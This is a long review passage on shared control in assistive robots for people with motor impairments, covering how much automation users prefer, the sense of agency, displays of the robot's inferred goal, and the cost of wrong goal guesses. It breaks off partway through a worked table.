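They used a robot arm to take objects from a shelf and put them in a basket. The software proposed movements that suited the situation and displayed them as arrows in smart glasses. The user selected a proposal and drove the arm along it with head movements, a joystick or buttons. The directions change during the task, unlike the fixed control modes of an ordinary arm, but the user still decides whether and how far the arm moves.

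All the participants completed the task, although many found the system tiring to learn. They then rated their preferred level of automation from 0 (fully manual) to 10 (fully automatic). The most common answer was 5. Most of the others chose various lower levels, and nobody chose the highest ones. They said they wanted to remain independent of technical devices, but also agreed that some automation would be useful or even essential for them.

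This is fairly good evidence that people at the fair disliked the idea of full automation. It is weaker evidence about what they would choose after trying it, because they had used neither fully manual nor fully automatic control in the study. A mark in the middle can mean that someone wants to split the work equally, or that they aren't sure. It also doesn't show which decisions they want the robot to make. Two people could both choose 5 when one wants to steer with occasional corrections from the robot and the other wants to pick an object and have the robot fetch it.

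Some participants asked for the option of manual control alongside the robot's proposals. This may be the more useful answer for a designer, since it shows which form of control participants missed. It also fits the preference for the joystick in Styler and colleagues' popcorn study.

### Severity, fatigue and effort

In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, the six participants with greater limitations gave significantly higher ratings for control, for effort and on average across the autonomy questions (p < 0.03). They also considered the robot more useful. At first, these results seem to support the idea that people with more severe impairments might want more automation because steering takes them more effort.

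However, the study found no significant interaction between severity and autonomy level, so it gives no clear evidence that the two groups preferred different modes. Those with greater limitations rated the robot more highly in general, but this does not show that they preferred more automation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think that people who can do more for themselves may expect more of a robot. With six people in one group and four in the other, the study could easily have missed a real difference in preference.

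The participants' comments don't consistently match the severity of their impairments either. The person who wanted to give one command was in the group with greater limitations. But a man in the other group, who had arthrogryposis, a condition that stiffens the joints, also thought that "autonomous mode is better for most things", unless the robot made an error. After a failed pick-up, he wanted it to ask him how to proceed.

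Changes within one person are more revealing because they can't come from differences between people. One of the wheelchair users, who had Parkinson's disease, felt he had "no choice but to choose the automated mode" when his symptoms made movement difficult, but he wanted to drive at other times. Another resident said she would use the automatic mode when she was tired or sore. Nejati Javaremi and Argall also note that pain and fatigue can change how much help a person needs during the day. Rehabilitation, ageing or a worsening condition can change it over a longer period.

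These remarks suggest that the effort of manual control at a given moment affects people's preferences more than their diagnosis does. That effort also depends on the input device. *Shared control for wheelchair interfaces*, a thesis on powered wheelchairs, reports that head arrays and sip-and-puff switches often cause frustration, fatigue and collisions. Someone who can use a joystick may therefore prefer to control a robot arm manually, while someone with a similar injury who needs a sip-and-puff switch may prefer the arm to act automatically.

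Practice can shift preferences the other way. The manual users in Kim and colleagues' study needed less time and fewer commands over the weeks. One resident in the wheelchair study preferred the automatic mode after her first session, but later favoured the two modes in which she drove. She had thought of herself as a bad driver, and the safety functions seem to have given her confidence.

A single short session may make manual control look too attractive, because the user hasn't yet spent a whole day steering while tired or in pain, or too unattractive, because she hasn't had time to become good at it. A more informative study would let the same people use both kinds of control for several weeks and record what they choose on good and bad days. People seem able to make such choices for themselves. In a pilot study reported in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive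 Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), all 17 participants, including four with spinal cord injuries, settled on a level of help.

### What volunteers without impairments can't tell us

Nejati Javaremi and Argall compared people with and without spinal cord injuries, and their results are one reason to be cautious about tests on non-disabled volunteers. The two groups reported significantly different levels of difficulty with the same three-axis joystick. The difficulty uninjured people reported depended strongly on the control device. The injured group's reports varied less between devices, though they found the sip-and-puff switch somewhat harder than the head array.

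Injured and uninjured people differed much less in how they gave commands. On most measures, such as how smoothly they moved the controls, injury made no significant difference. Data from uninjured volunteers may therefore help engineers build software that recognises when a user is struggling. Uninjured volunteers are a poorer guide to how hard a task feels to a disabled user, and so to how much help would be worth the loss of control. The injured participants were older, 45 on average compared with 27, and seven of the eight were men, so injury may not explain all the differences.

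Even if a volunteer and a disabled user could operate the controls equally well, they would have different alternatives, because the volunteer can eat without the robot after the experiment. One of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants, who had very limited movement, noticed the robot's shortcomings but said that using it "totally beats going hungry". People in this position may accept an imperfect automatic robot that volunteers would reject. They may also want control for reasons that volunteers don't have. Goldau and colleagues' participants, for example, did not want to depend on technical devices.

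These differences can have opposite effects, so researchers can't correct a result from volunteers by assuming that disabled people want more help, or less. The two groups may still share some preferences. Viswanathan and colleagues cite two studies in which people without cognitive impairments accepted a system more readily, or found it less frustrating, when they had more control, even though the automatic version performed better. The care-home residents similarly liked help that let them keep driving.

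## Why does assistance reduce the feeling of being in control?

People can feel less in control even when a robot helps them well. In the grasping experiment by Javdani and colleagues, participants finished faster with continuous help but felt more in control with blending. Psychologists call the experience of causing and controlling an action and its effects the sense of agency. It differs from a belief about one's abilities. As *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration* explains, a person who has never tried to lift a weight can believe that she could, but she has a sense of agency over the lifting only when she does it. Likewise, a user may be sure that she can operate a robot arm and still feel that a particular movement wasn't hers.

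### Expected and actual outcomes

The best-known explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts the result and compares this prediction with what the senses detect. If the two match, the person feels that she caused the event. A mismatch weakens this feeling, and a large enough mismatch removes it.

Suppose a user pushes the joystick to the right and expects the robot's hand to go right. If the software turns the movement 45 degrees forward, her prediction is wrong, even if the new direction is better for reaching the cup. The model therefore implies that even useful help can reduce the sense of agency if it noticeably changes the movement.

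But people can also feel in control of movements they didn't make. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants stood still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them reached forward and moved his or her own arms. When participants heard an instruction for each movement, they reported feeling some control over the helper's hands.

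Synofzik and colleagues explain such cases by distinguishing the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The feeling comes from the person's movement signals and what she perceives. The judgement also draws on what she knows and believes about the situation, such as whether somebody helped her. According to a related theory, cue integration, people rely most on whichever information seems most reliable at the time.

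### How researchers measure it

Questionnaires measure the judgement by asking people after a task how far they controlled or caused what happened, and the answers can depend on how the task ended. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), participants steered a dot to a square that changed unpredictably between white and blue. A trial succeeded if the square was white when the dot arrived and failed if it was blue, so the steering was almost the same either way. Participants still felt that they had been more in control after a success. Similarly, a user might rate her control over a feeding robot more highly because she got the strawberry.

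Intentional binding is meant to measure the feeling of control without asking people about it. People tend to underestimate the time between their own action and its effect. In an experiment, for example, a person might press a key, hear a tone half a second later and estimate the gap. Researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

It isn't clear that binding measures the same thing as a questionnaire. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014) tested this with tones that either the participant or a computer triggered. It compared participants' ratings with binding and with sensory attenuation, the tendency to perceive the effects of one's own actions as weaker. Binding and attenuation did not correlate significantly with each other or with the ratings. *Diverging implicit measurement of sense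 of agency* (Siebertz and Jansen, 2022) found that even two common ways of measuring binding gave diverging results in the same people.

*Intentional Binding Merely A Procedural Confound* raises another objection. The usual experiments compare trials in which people act with trials in which they don't, so the shorter time estimates could come from the presence of an action and have little to do with agency. Binding also requires a delay between the action and its effect, which is awkward for a robot arm that should respond at once.

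### Five levels of help with a robot arm

Collier and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how the sense of agency changes with the assistance level α. Their 24 participants came from a university research pool, and more than half were under 25. They moved a robot's hand in all three directions by pushing and twisting a joystick, so they didn't have to switch modes. The robot was given the target object, so it could not guess the wrong one, and it always aimed straight for a point in front of that object.

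In each of five rounds, participants grasped a small can of tomato paste twice, without knowing the assistance levels. Across the rounds, the second attempts used α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in random order. Participants said which attempt had involved more help and then rated the second one on four statements. One was that the arm had moved as they wanted, as if it obeyed their will. Two others were that they had controlled the movement and that they had caused it. The fourth, worded negatively, was that the arm had not moved as they intended.

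Agency scores on all four items fell as α rose. Scores at α = 0.5 differed significantly from those at every other level, but the differences between 0 and 0.25, and between 0.75 and 1, were not significant on any item. Most of the loss therefore seems to happen in the middle of the range, although a study of 24 people could miss smaller losses at the ends.

Wrong guesses can't explain this result, but the user's preferred route could still differ from the robot's. A user might line up the hand with the can before moving it forward, while the robot planned a diagonal path. At α = 1, the hand went straight towards the can whichever way she pushed. She could still control its speed and stop it, but that was not enough to keep the scores up.

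The participants also knew how the help worked, because the researchers had explained α with a diagram and let them practise setting it. Just before rating an attempt, they had to judge how much help it involved. Someone who had decided that the robot did most of the work may have given herself less credit for that reason alone. But participants could usually perceive the difference in help. Most answered correctly when the two levels differed by at least 0.2, though most thought the levels were equal when they differed by 0.1.

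### Does a better path cost agency?

Participants who reported more agency also moved the hand along longer, less efficient paths. The correlation was 0.52, so differences in agency scores account for about 27% of the variation in path length. Collier and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency may trade off against performance.

Raising α in the system shortened the path and reduced the sense of agency, so a designer choosing α has to trade one against the other. But the correlation between path length and agency doesn't show that a better path makes people feel less in control. If α affected each separately, the two would be correlated even if neither influenced the other. A better test would compare people at the same α to see whether those with shorter paths felt less in control.

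Path length is also an odd measure of performance in this task. There were no obstacles, so the best path was a straight line, which is what the robot planned. A long path means the hand departed from the robot's plan, and a common reason would be that the user was steering. The correlation may partly arise because people feel more agency when more of the movement is their own.

The test of the correlation between agency and path length treats the data as 120 independent observations, but they come from 24 people who each contributed five. This makes the p-value less informative and the strength of the link less certain. It doesn't cast doubt on the fall in agency, which appeared on all four items and was large between the low and high levels.

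### The angle between command and movement

The comparator model suggests that the size of the mismatch should matter more than α itself. Collier and colleagues measure the mismatch with the disagreement angle, the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the robot's hand moves.

In the worked example of blending, the user's command and the robot's were perpendicular and equally strong, so the tangent of the disagreement angle was α / (1 − α). If the commands are only 30 degrees apart, the same assistance levels produce much smaller angles.

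| α | Commands 90° apart | Commands 30° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 0.25 | 18° | 7° |
| 0.5 | 45° | 15° |
| 0.75 | 72° | 23° |
| 1 | 90° | 30° |

A user whose command is 30 degrees from the robot's could therefore see less deviation at α = 0.75 than a user whose command is perpendicular to it sees at α = 0.5. When the commands are perpendicular, the angle grows by 18 degrees in the first and last steps and by 27 degrees in each of the two middle ones. The agency scores also changed most in the middle steps. This similarity is only suggestive, because participants' commands were rarely exactly perpendicular to the robot's, and a five-point rating scale can flatten differences near its ends.

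If the average takes the strength of each command into account, the deviation also depends on how hard the user pushes. When α = 0.5 and her command is half as strong as the robot's, the hand moves 63 degrees away from the direction she wants, compared with 45 degrees for commands of equal strength. A person who steers gently to be careful would then get a larger deviation than one who pushes hard.

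In Collier and colleagues' data, agency scores tended to be lower when the average angle was larger. Software can calculate the angle while the robot moves, so Collier and colleagues suggest using it to monitor part of the user's sense of agency without interrupting the task. However, α again affects both the angle and the agency score, and the angle is always zero at α = 0. To be useful, the angle would have to predict how agency differs between people or moments at the same α.

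Collier and colleagues think the disagreement angle reflects the feeling of agency rather than the judgement of it, but they compared the angle only with a questionnaire, which measures the judgement. They also assume that users always expect the hand to go where they push. But someone who has learned that any push sends the hand to the can may not be surprised by even a large angle. The angle also doesn't measure changes in speed. If blending only slows the hand, the angle is zero, although the user may well notice the delay.

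### Where users set the dial

Participants could then choose α themselves with a dial, before or during each attempt. They grasped a thin bottle, which was easy, and a golf ball on a tee, which required more precision. Each person made eight attempts, for a total of 192. The researchers told participants that speed didn't matter.

The average α was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the attempts, around 1 in 20.3% and at 0 in 4.7%. In two thirds of the attempts, participants didn't change the setting after starting. Only 15.6% included a change large enough for people to notice reliably. Collier and colleagues suspect that operating the dial took too much attention.

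The settings near 0.5 are weak evidence of what participants preferred because the dial started at 0.5 every time. Some may have wanted equal shares, and others may have left the dial where it was. The attempts at either end are more informative. About 39 were near 1, where the sense of agency was lowest, and only nine were at 0. Five people who chose full help almost every time could account for all 39, so this doesn't establish what most people want. But it suggests that some people will accept a low sense of agency even when there is no hurry.

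The study did not recruit disabled users, and Collier and colleagues caution against applying its results directly to them because disabled users may experience agency differently.

### When help leaves agency intact or raises it

In other experiments, help improved performance without reducing the sense of agency. In the study by Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 17 students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. In half the trials, once the dot was heading roughly toward the square, the computer ignored key presses that would have turned it away. The dot responded to each key press after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds.

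At the two longer delays, the students reached the square faster with help and felt more in control, although the computer ignored 44% and 50% of their key presses. Only one student noticed the pattern. The researchers propose that when people can't easily tell what a single key press does, they infer from their success that they are in control.

However, success didn't fully make up for the delay. With help and a delay of 400 milliseconds, students performed about as well as they did without help at 100 milliseconds, but they still felt less in control. At 100 milliseconds, help made no significant difference to their speed or their sense of agency. Because help barely improved performance at that delay, we can't tell from this result whether success matters less when the dot responds quickly.

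Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, increased the amount of help in small steps. Sixty people, 30 in each of two experiments, used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. With 33% automation, the software reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by 33%. This is the same weighted average as in blending, but applied to positions:

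displayed position = α × centre of the bar + (1 − α) × position from the joystick

If the centre is 10 cm from the edge of the screen and the joystick would put the cursor at 8 cm, 90% automation displays it at 9.8 cm. Participants felt more in control at 33% automation than without help. Their ratings from 66% to 90% did not differ significantly from those without help, and were lower only at 95% and 100%. The robot arm's users, by contrast, already reported feeling significantly less in control at α = 0.5.

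The same percentage of assistance can evidently have very different effects. The cursor's users were already trying to reach the centre of the bar, so the correction moved the cursor closer to where they wanted it at that moment. The correction was also small as long as they tracked the bar well. At 100%, the cursor followed the bar perfectly whatever they did with the joystick. Their ratings of their own performance kept rising, but their sense of agency dropped, so good results alone were not enough to maintain that sense.

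Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) found a similar result for braking in a driving simulator study, *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*. A car suddenly cut in front of each of the 19 male drivers and slowed down. In half the trials, the system started braking after 100 milliseconds, whereas drivers in pilot tests took about 700 milliseconds to reach the pedal. The system did what the drivers were about to do anyway, only sooner. They rated their driving higher with this help, and their average sense of agency stayed above 5.1 out of 7 with and without it. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, driving automation had considerably reduced the sense of agency.

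### When the machine makes the decision

People can feel less in control even if the machine doesn't alter their movement. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), 13 people supervised a simulated aircraft and had to avoid other aircraft on its path. Without automation, they chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. As automation increased, the autopilot took over choosing the heading, then setting it as well, and finally the button press.

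At each step, participants felt less strongly that they had caused the manoeuvre. Their estimates of the time between the command and its result also grew longer, which suggests weaker binding. They pressed the same button in three of the four conditions, so whether they acted can't explain the differences between those three. The effect on binding did not appear at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds.

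The comparator model alone can't easily explain this result. The button did what participants expected in all three conditions, but they felt less agency when they hadn't chosen the heading. Choosing therefore seems to contribute to the sense of agency before there is any outcome to compare. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment with a similar result, in which people felt the most agency when they had the most options and the least when they had only one.

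Losing control over either the goal or the motion can reduce a user's sense of agency. A feeding robot that selects the next bite may therefore reduce it even if the user starts every movement and the robot moves exactly as she expects.

### Help that users can feel

An assistive robot also differs from a cursor because its help is often physical and hard to miss. In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (Endo, Fröhner and colleagues, 2020), 22 people held a handle and moved a cursor to one of three targets. In some blocks of trials, the handle briefly pushed them towards the right target, and in others towards a wrong one.

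Participants rated their sense of agency highest without a push, at 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 with a correct push and 0.56 with a wrong one. Endo and colleagues emphasise that people reported stronger agency with appropriate help, but this is true only in comparison with the wrong push, and even that difference was not quite significant (p < 0.07). The order was different for binding, with participants underestimating the delay by 78 milliseconds with a correct push, 56 with none and 47 with a wrong one, but the overall effect of the push on binding was not significant.

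Correct physical help may therefore reduce the sense of agency less than wrong help does, but still reduce it. *Promoting Motor Variability During Robotic Assistance Enhances Motor Learning of Dynamic Tasks* found that people's sense of agency decreased with every form of assistance tested when a robot helped them learn to control a pendulum. The size of the decrease did not differ significantly between the forms of assistance.

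### Serving the movement or replacing it

The experiments differ in what the help did, but also in whether participants knew about it.

| Study | What the help did | Did participants know about it? | Sense of agency compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collier and colleagues | Turned the hand towards the robot's path | Yes, but not how much they were getting | Significantly lower from α = 0.5 |
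| Berberian and colleagues | Chose a manoeuvre, then set it and carried it out | Yes | Lower with each step |
| Endo and colleagues | Pushed the user's hand towards the right target | They could feel it | Slightly lower, not significant |
| Wen and colleagues, moving dot | Ignored wrong key presses | No | Higher when the dot responded slowly |
| Ueda and colleagues | Moved the cursor closer to the target | No | Higher at 33%, lower from 95% |
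| Wen and colleagues, braking | Braked earlier than the driver could | No | Unchanged |

Participants' feeling of control stayed the same or rose only in the three experiments where they didn't know they were being helped. They may have mistaken the computer's work for their own skill. This makes it hard to apply the results to assistive robots, because someone who uses a robot arm every day will know that it helps her.

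People can keep a sense of agency while knowingly accepting some help, so secrecy probably isn't the whole explanation. Ueda and colleagues cite a study by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) in which help raised the sense of agency even though participants had been told about it. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review, describes a study of assisted mouse pointing in which participants also knew about the help. Binding persisted with mild assistance and weakened with medium and high assistance.

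A more promising explanation for designers is that users keep feeling in control when the help carries out the movement they are already trying to make, and feel less in control when it substitutes another. Early braking and a steadier cursor help with the user's own movement, whereas the robot arm followed its own straight path, even though it headed for the right can. This would also explain why Wang and colleagues' participants felt more in control of an arm that copied their hand movements less exactly, since it departed from them only where the task allowed.

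None of these experiments tests the explanation cleanly, because they also differ in their tasks, their machines and what participants knew. A cleaner test would keep α the same and change only the robot's route. In one condition the robot would go straight to the can, and in the other it would follow the kind of path the user took without help. Participants would know about the assistance in both. If they felt more agency in the second condition, designers could preserve some of that feeling by adapting the robot's route to the user, without reducing the help it gives.

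A robot can raise its user's sense of agency without giving them more control, though. According to *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, people feel more agency over an automated object if it also responds to their actions in ways unrelated to the task. A robot arm with such responses could get better ratings while still taking a route its user doesn't want.

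## Does it help if users can see what the robot is about to do?

A robot's movements would bother users less if they knew what it was about to do, so several teams have built displays that show the goal the robot has inferred or the path it plans to take. These displays often make people more willing to let the robot work, but they don't always make people like the help more.

### Why one push can produce different movements

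In direct teleoperation, the same push in the same control mode always moves the robot's hand in the same direction. In blending, the movement also depends on the probabilities the software currently assigns to the possible goals, which researchers call the robot's belief.

Suppose a red cup is diagonally ahead of the robot's hand on the left, a blue cup is diagonally ahead on the right, and the user pushes straight forward. While both cups are equally likely targets, a typical blending system gives no help and the hand moves straight forward. If the software then predicts that the user wants the blue cup and sets α to 0.5, the same push moves the hand 22.5 degrees to the right of straight ahead, or 22.5 degrees to the left if it predicts the red cup.

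The speed can change too. If the user lets go of the joystick at α = 0.5, the software averages the robot's command with zero, so the hand moves at half the planned speed.

The user can't see the robot's estimate of her goal, so she has to guess it from the movement, which can mislead her. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020) describes an arm that briefly moves away from the right object because of a joint limit. The user may then doubt that the robot has understood what she wants.

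### Predictable and legible movement

A movement is predictable if it matches what the user expects, and legible if it reveals the goal early. The two can conflict. For example, two cups might stand 40 cm ahead of the robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and one 10 cm to the right. If the robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, most people would expect its hand to move in a straight line. That line starts only 14 degrees off centre, so for a while it could lead to either cup. Swinging further to the right first would reveal the goal sooner, but that path is longer and probably not how the user would steer.

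Bowman and colleagues think that bystanders may need a robot's movement to show what it is going to do, while operators may want control that feels natural. An operator reaching for a cup already knows which one she wants and only needs to find out whether the robot has inferred the same one. A display can show her this while the robot's hand takes the path she expects.

### Showing the goal or the whole path

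Brooks and Szafir tested such a display with 27 people, who used a Fetch robot to grasp four objects on a table. All wore an augmented-reality headset, which adds virtual images to the wearer's view. One group saw no information about the robot's plan. The second saw a sphere around the object the robot had inferred as the goal. The third saw the sphere and virtual copies of the gripper along its planned path. Everyone started with direct teleoperation and then used blending with α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99 in random order.

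| | No display | Goal only | Goal and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the movement without user input | 32.7% | 38.8% | 58.2% |
| Predictability (1 to 5) | 2.22 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| System Usability Scale (0 to 100) | 63.1 | 64.7 | 77.0 |

People who saw the goal and the path let the robot move without their input for significantly more of the time (p = 0.010) and rated it significantly more predictable (p = 0.031). The sphere alone did not significantly change either measure. Even with the full display, people rated the robot's predictability near the middle of the scale.

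The display improved users' understanding but didn't clearly improve their opinion of the system, since usability did not differ significantly between the groups. But with only about nine people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 14 points. Brooks and Szafir treat time without input as acceptance, although some users may have stopped giving input to study the display. They didn't measure users' sense of agency.

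### Displays for wheelchair users

A wheelchair that avoids obstacles can confuse its driver by turning when she didn't ask it to. *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance* (Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris, 2018) describes a headset display that showed where the driver's current command would take the wheelchair over the next two seconds. Green circles marked obstacles likely to make the software intervene. One arrow showed the joystick command and another showed the corrected command, so the driver could see the angle between them.

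Sixteen able-bodied people drove a course with narrow passages and a doorway, some with the display and some with a blank headset. The most popular feature was the picture from a camera behind the seat, which meant drivers didn't have to look round. This suggests drivers may value information about their surroundings more than an explanation of what the software is doing.

A later system, described in *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality* (Zolotas and Demiris, 2020), helped users recover faster after the wheelchair responded in a way they didn't expect. Faster recovery is a practical benefit, but it doesn't show that users liked the assistance more.

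### How displays change what users do

Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues displayed the robot's belief as percentages in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024). In an online study, 25 people watched the start of a robot's movement and chose whether to steer it or let it continue. They let it continue significantly more often when they could see the percentages. Ten people who controlled a real robot arm also gave fewer commands with the display and preferred having it.

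The team explains this with a simple model, in which people favour commands with a low cost:

cost of a command = change in distance to the goal + displayed probability of that goal × size of the command

Suppose the user wants a fork, and a push would bring the hand 1 cm closer to it. If the display gives the fork a probability of 90%, the push has a cost of −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, barely better than doing nothing, which has a cost of 0. At 10%, the cost is −0.9, so steering is much more worthwhile. The model therefore predicts that people will let go when the robot is right and step in when it is wrong. Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people do both, but they report significance tests only for letting go and giving fewer commands, and they don't test wrong guesses separately.

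The team then built this model into the robot's software, so that it considered what the user had seen when interpreting commands. Twelve people gave fewer commands with this version and found the robot easier to control. However, this version also raised α whenever the user let go, so the display may not account for all of the improvement.

### When the goal is enough

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of feedback without changing the software that controlled the robot. The 25 participants worked with the robot to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling from a cluttered table. The feedback was either shown on a tablet or spoken, and it gave either the inferred goal alone or that goal along with the probabilities of several goals.

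With every kind of feedback, the robot's inferred goal matched the user's more of the time and changed less often than without feedback. The software was the same throughout, so people must have steered differently once they knew what the robot had inferred. Adding the probabilities brought no significant further improvement.

Trust improved less consistently. After correction for multiple comparisons, it rose significantly only when the tablet showed the goal alone during the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. Participants also chose their favourite arrangement for each task:

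| Favourite arrangement | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | 1 | 2 |
| Shared autonomy without feedback | 2 | 1 |
| Spoken goal | 3 | 4 |
| Spoken goal and probabilities | 0 | 2 |
| Goal on the tablet | 6 | 12 |
| Goal and probabilities on the tablet | 13 | 4 |

Most people therefore chose help with a visual display. Few chose help without feedback, and equally few chose direct teleoperation. Since participants named only their favourite, we can't tell how many would have chosen direct teleoperation if the display had been unavailable.

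Showing only the goal worked here but not in Brooks and Szafir's study. One possible reason is that a cluttered table gives the robot more chances to pick the wrong object, so knowing the goal is more useful. The two studies also measured different things. Knowing the goal may be enough for a user to correct the robot, but a user deciding whether to give up control may also want to know how the arm will move.

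### Cues in the movement itself

A robot can also show its plan by how it responds to commands. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, the arm responds readily to commands towards the inferred goal and sluggishly to others. When its confidence in that goal is half of what it needs to start actively guiding the user, the resistance is 1 unit towards the goal, 2 sideways and 3 away from it.

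These cues reduced the disagreement between the user's commands and the robot's. Ordinary blending did not reduce it compared with direct teleoperation, and increased it when participants repeatedly switched between goals. Most participants preferred the version with cues, but the cues also guided the hand, so we can't tell how much of their preference came from understanding the robot better.

*SUBTA* (Liu, Baskaran and colleagues, 2026) likewise combined clearer visual feedback with several kinds of movement support for two robot arms. The 12 participants reported less mental demand than with standard teleoperation and found the interventions predictable, but the display was only one part of the system.

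*Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026) gives clearer evidence of what a display can do by itself. Its 17 participants saw the normally invisible position towards which the robot's controller was pulling the arm. They completed lifting tasks 24% faster with the display, but their ratings of workload and usability didn't change significantly.

### What displays cost in attention

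A display helps only if the user looks at it. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021), ten people guided a robot arm while playing a computer game on a screen at right angles to the arm. Information about what the robot had inferred came from the computer screen, an augmented-reality headset, a wristband that squeezed and vibrated when the robot needed guidance, or the headset and wristband together.

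The headset alone didn't significantly reduce the time people spent steering compared with the screen, although they were confident they understood what the robot intended to do. With the wristband, they scored higher in the game because they didn't have to keep watching the robot. The combination required the least steering, and participants liked it best.

To time the wristband's alerts, Mullen and colleagues calculated how much worse the robot's next movement would be, on average, than the best movement for each likely goal. Suppose two cups are 40 cm ahead, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. Moving 1 cm straight ahead brings the robot only about 0.03 cm less progress towards either cup than moving directly towards it. When the cups are only 10 cm ahead, the difference is about 0.3 cm. The robot can therefore wait to ask for guidance until the choice between the cups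 starts to matter.

Too much information can also interfere with the task. One participant in Belsare and colleagues' study found the spoken probabilities "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". Some others liked hearing only the goal, because they didn't have to look away from the robot.

Belsare and colleagues recruited their participants on a university campus and still want to test the displays with people who have motor impairments. Such displays may have greater drawbacks for disabled users. Several of Mullen and colleagues' participants disliked wearing the headset for long, and someone who can't take it off herself may mind more. A person who steers the robot with head movements may also find it hard to glance at a tablet without accidentally giving a command.

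### Help that starts abruptly, comes late or pulls back

Even a user who knows the robot's goal may be surprised by when the help starts. In Brooks and Szafir's system, help began once one goal had a probability above 50%. Because the robot's share of control, α, was then 0.99, a tiny change in that probability could give the robot control of almost the whole movement. Raising α gradually would avoid this jump, but the help might then come too late.

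With Dragan and Srinivasa's distance-based measure of confidence, α stays low until the hand is close to the goal. On a crowded table, the user may already have steered around the obstacles by then. This timing is better when the hard part is lining up the gripper, but the user may have a definite idea of how to finish the grasp. Bowman and colleagues warn that people can feel they are losing control near the end of a reach, when the robot takes over and makes a different grasping movement from theirs.

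The robot can also pull against a user's correction because its estimate of what she wants takes time to change. Suppose each push towards the red cup doubles the estimated odds that she wants it rather than the blue one. Six pushes take the odds from even to 64 to 1. If she then changes her mind, she needs six equally clear pushes towards the blue cup to make the odds even again, and the robot may pull towards the red cup in the meantime.

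A system can respond faster by giving more weight to the latest command, but then a small slip can change the inferred goal. The guidance-field system combines the direction of the latest command with a comparison over the last six commands. A display could make the remaining delay easier to tolerate, because the user would see the red cup's probability drop as she steered away from it.

Users in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) seemed to notice such problems. They complained that one existing method "often resisted their inputs" and that another "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Eleven of the 12 users preferred a new method, which they rated as better at inferring their goals, and the twelfth preferred direct teleoperation. If better inference prevents most of the conflicts, users may need a display less.

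### Explanation and practice

Explaining how the help works doesn't seem to be enough to keep people feeling in control. Collier and colleagues' participants knew how blending worked, but their sense of agency still fell as α rose. Without a comparison group that received no explanation, we can't tell whether the explanation made the fall smaller.

Practice can make some help more acceptable. Wang and colleagues tested a robot arm that copied hand movements, but less exactly where the task allowed. One participant disliked the robot's adjustments at first, but found that the work went more smoothly after getting used to them. In the end, 18 of the 20 participants preferred the version with adjustments.

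Practice probably helps most when the robot responds similarly each time to the same command. When the robot infers the user's goal, users can learn the general rule, for example that it pulls harder near an object, but they still can't see which object it has inferred. Researchers could test whether a display speeds up this learning by having one group practise with it and another without it over several sessions, then removing it. If those who had used the display could still predict the robot's movements, new users might need a headset only for the first few days.

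## What does a wrong guess about the user's goal cost?

A display can show a user that the robot has inferred the wrong goal, but she still has to correct the mistake. This can take much more time than the help would have saved, so a robot often has to be quite sure of the goal before its help is worth having.

### How a wrong guess wastes time

Suppose a red cup is to the left of the robot's hand and a blue cup is to the right. The user wants the blue cup, but the software infers the red one, and the hand moves left at 5 cm per second. She notices after 2 seconds. If she was raising the hand, she needs another 2 seconds to switch to the control mode that moves it sideways. By then the hand is 20 cm off course.

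She pushes right. If α is 0.5, her command and the robot's cancel out, so the hand stays still. Suppose her pushes take 4 seconds to outweigh the earlier evidence for the red cup. The hand then needs 4 more seconds to return to where the error began.

The error has delayed the user by 12 seconds, although the hand moved the wrong way for only 4 of them. If a display had immediately revealed the wrong goal, the hand would have strayed only 10 cm and the delay would have been 8 seconds. The hand would still have stood still for 4 of those seconds, until the software changed its estimate.

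### When the robot's own movement counts as evidence

An error can last even longer if the software infers the user's goal from the hand's position, because the robot helped to put the hand there. Once the robot has carried the hand 20 cm towards the red cup, the software rates that cup as a more likely goal. It then raises α, and the robot pulls the hand closer still.

Dragan and Srinivasa's distance-based confidence measure can produce this loop. Suppose again that α equals the confidence and that the robot gives no help beyond 40 cm. The software picks the red cup, the nearest object, and the user pushes directly away from it as hard as she can.

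| Distance to the red cup | α | What the hand does |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.25 | Moves away at half speed |
| 20 cm | 0.5 | Stands still |
| 10 cm | 0.75 | Moves towards the cup at half speed |

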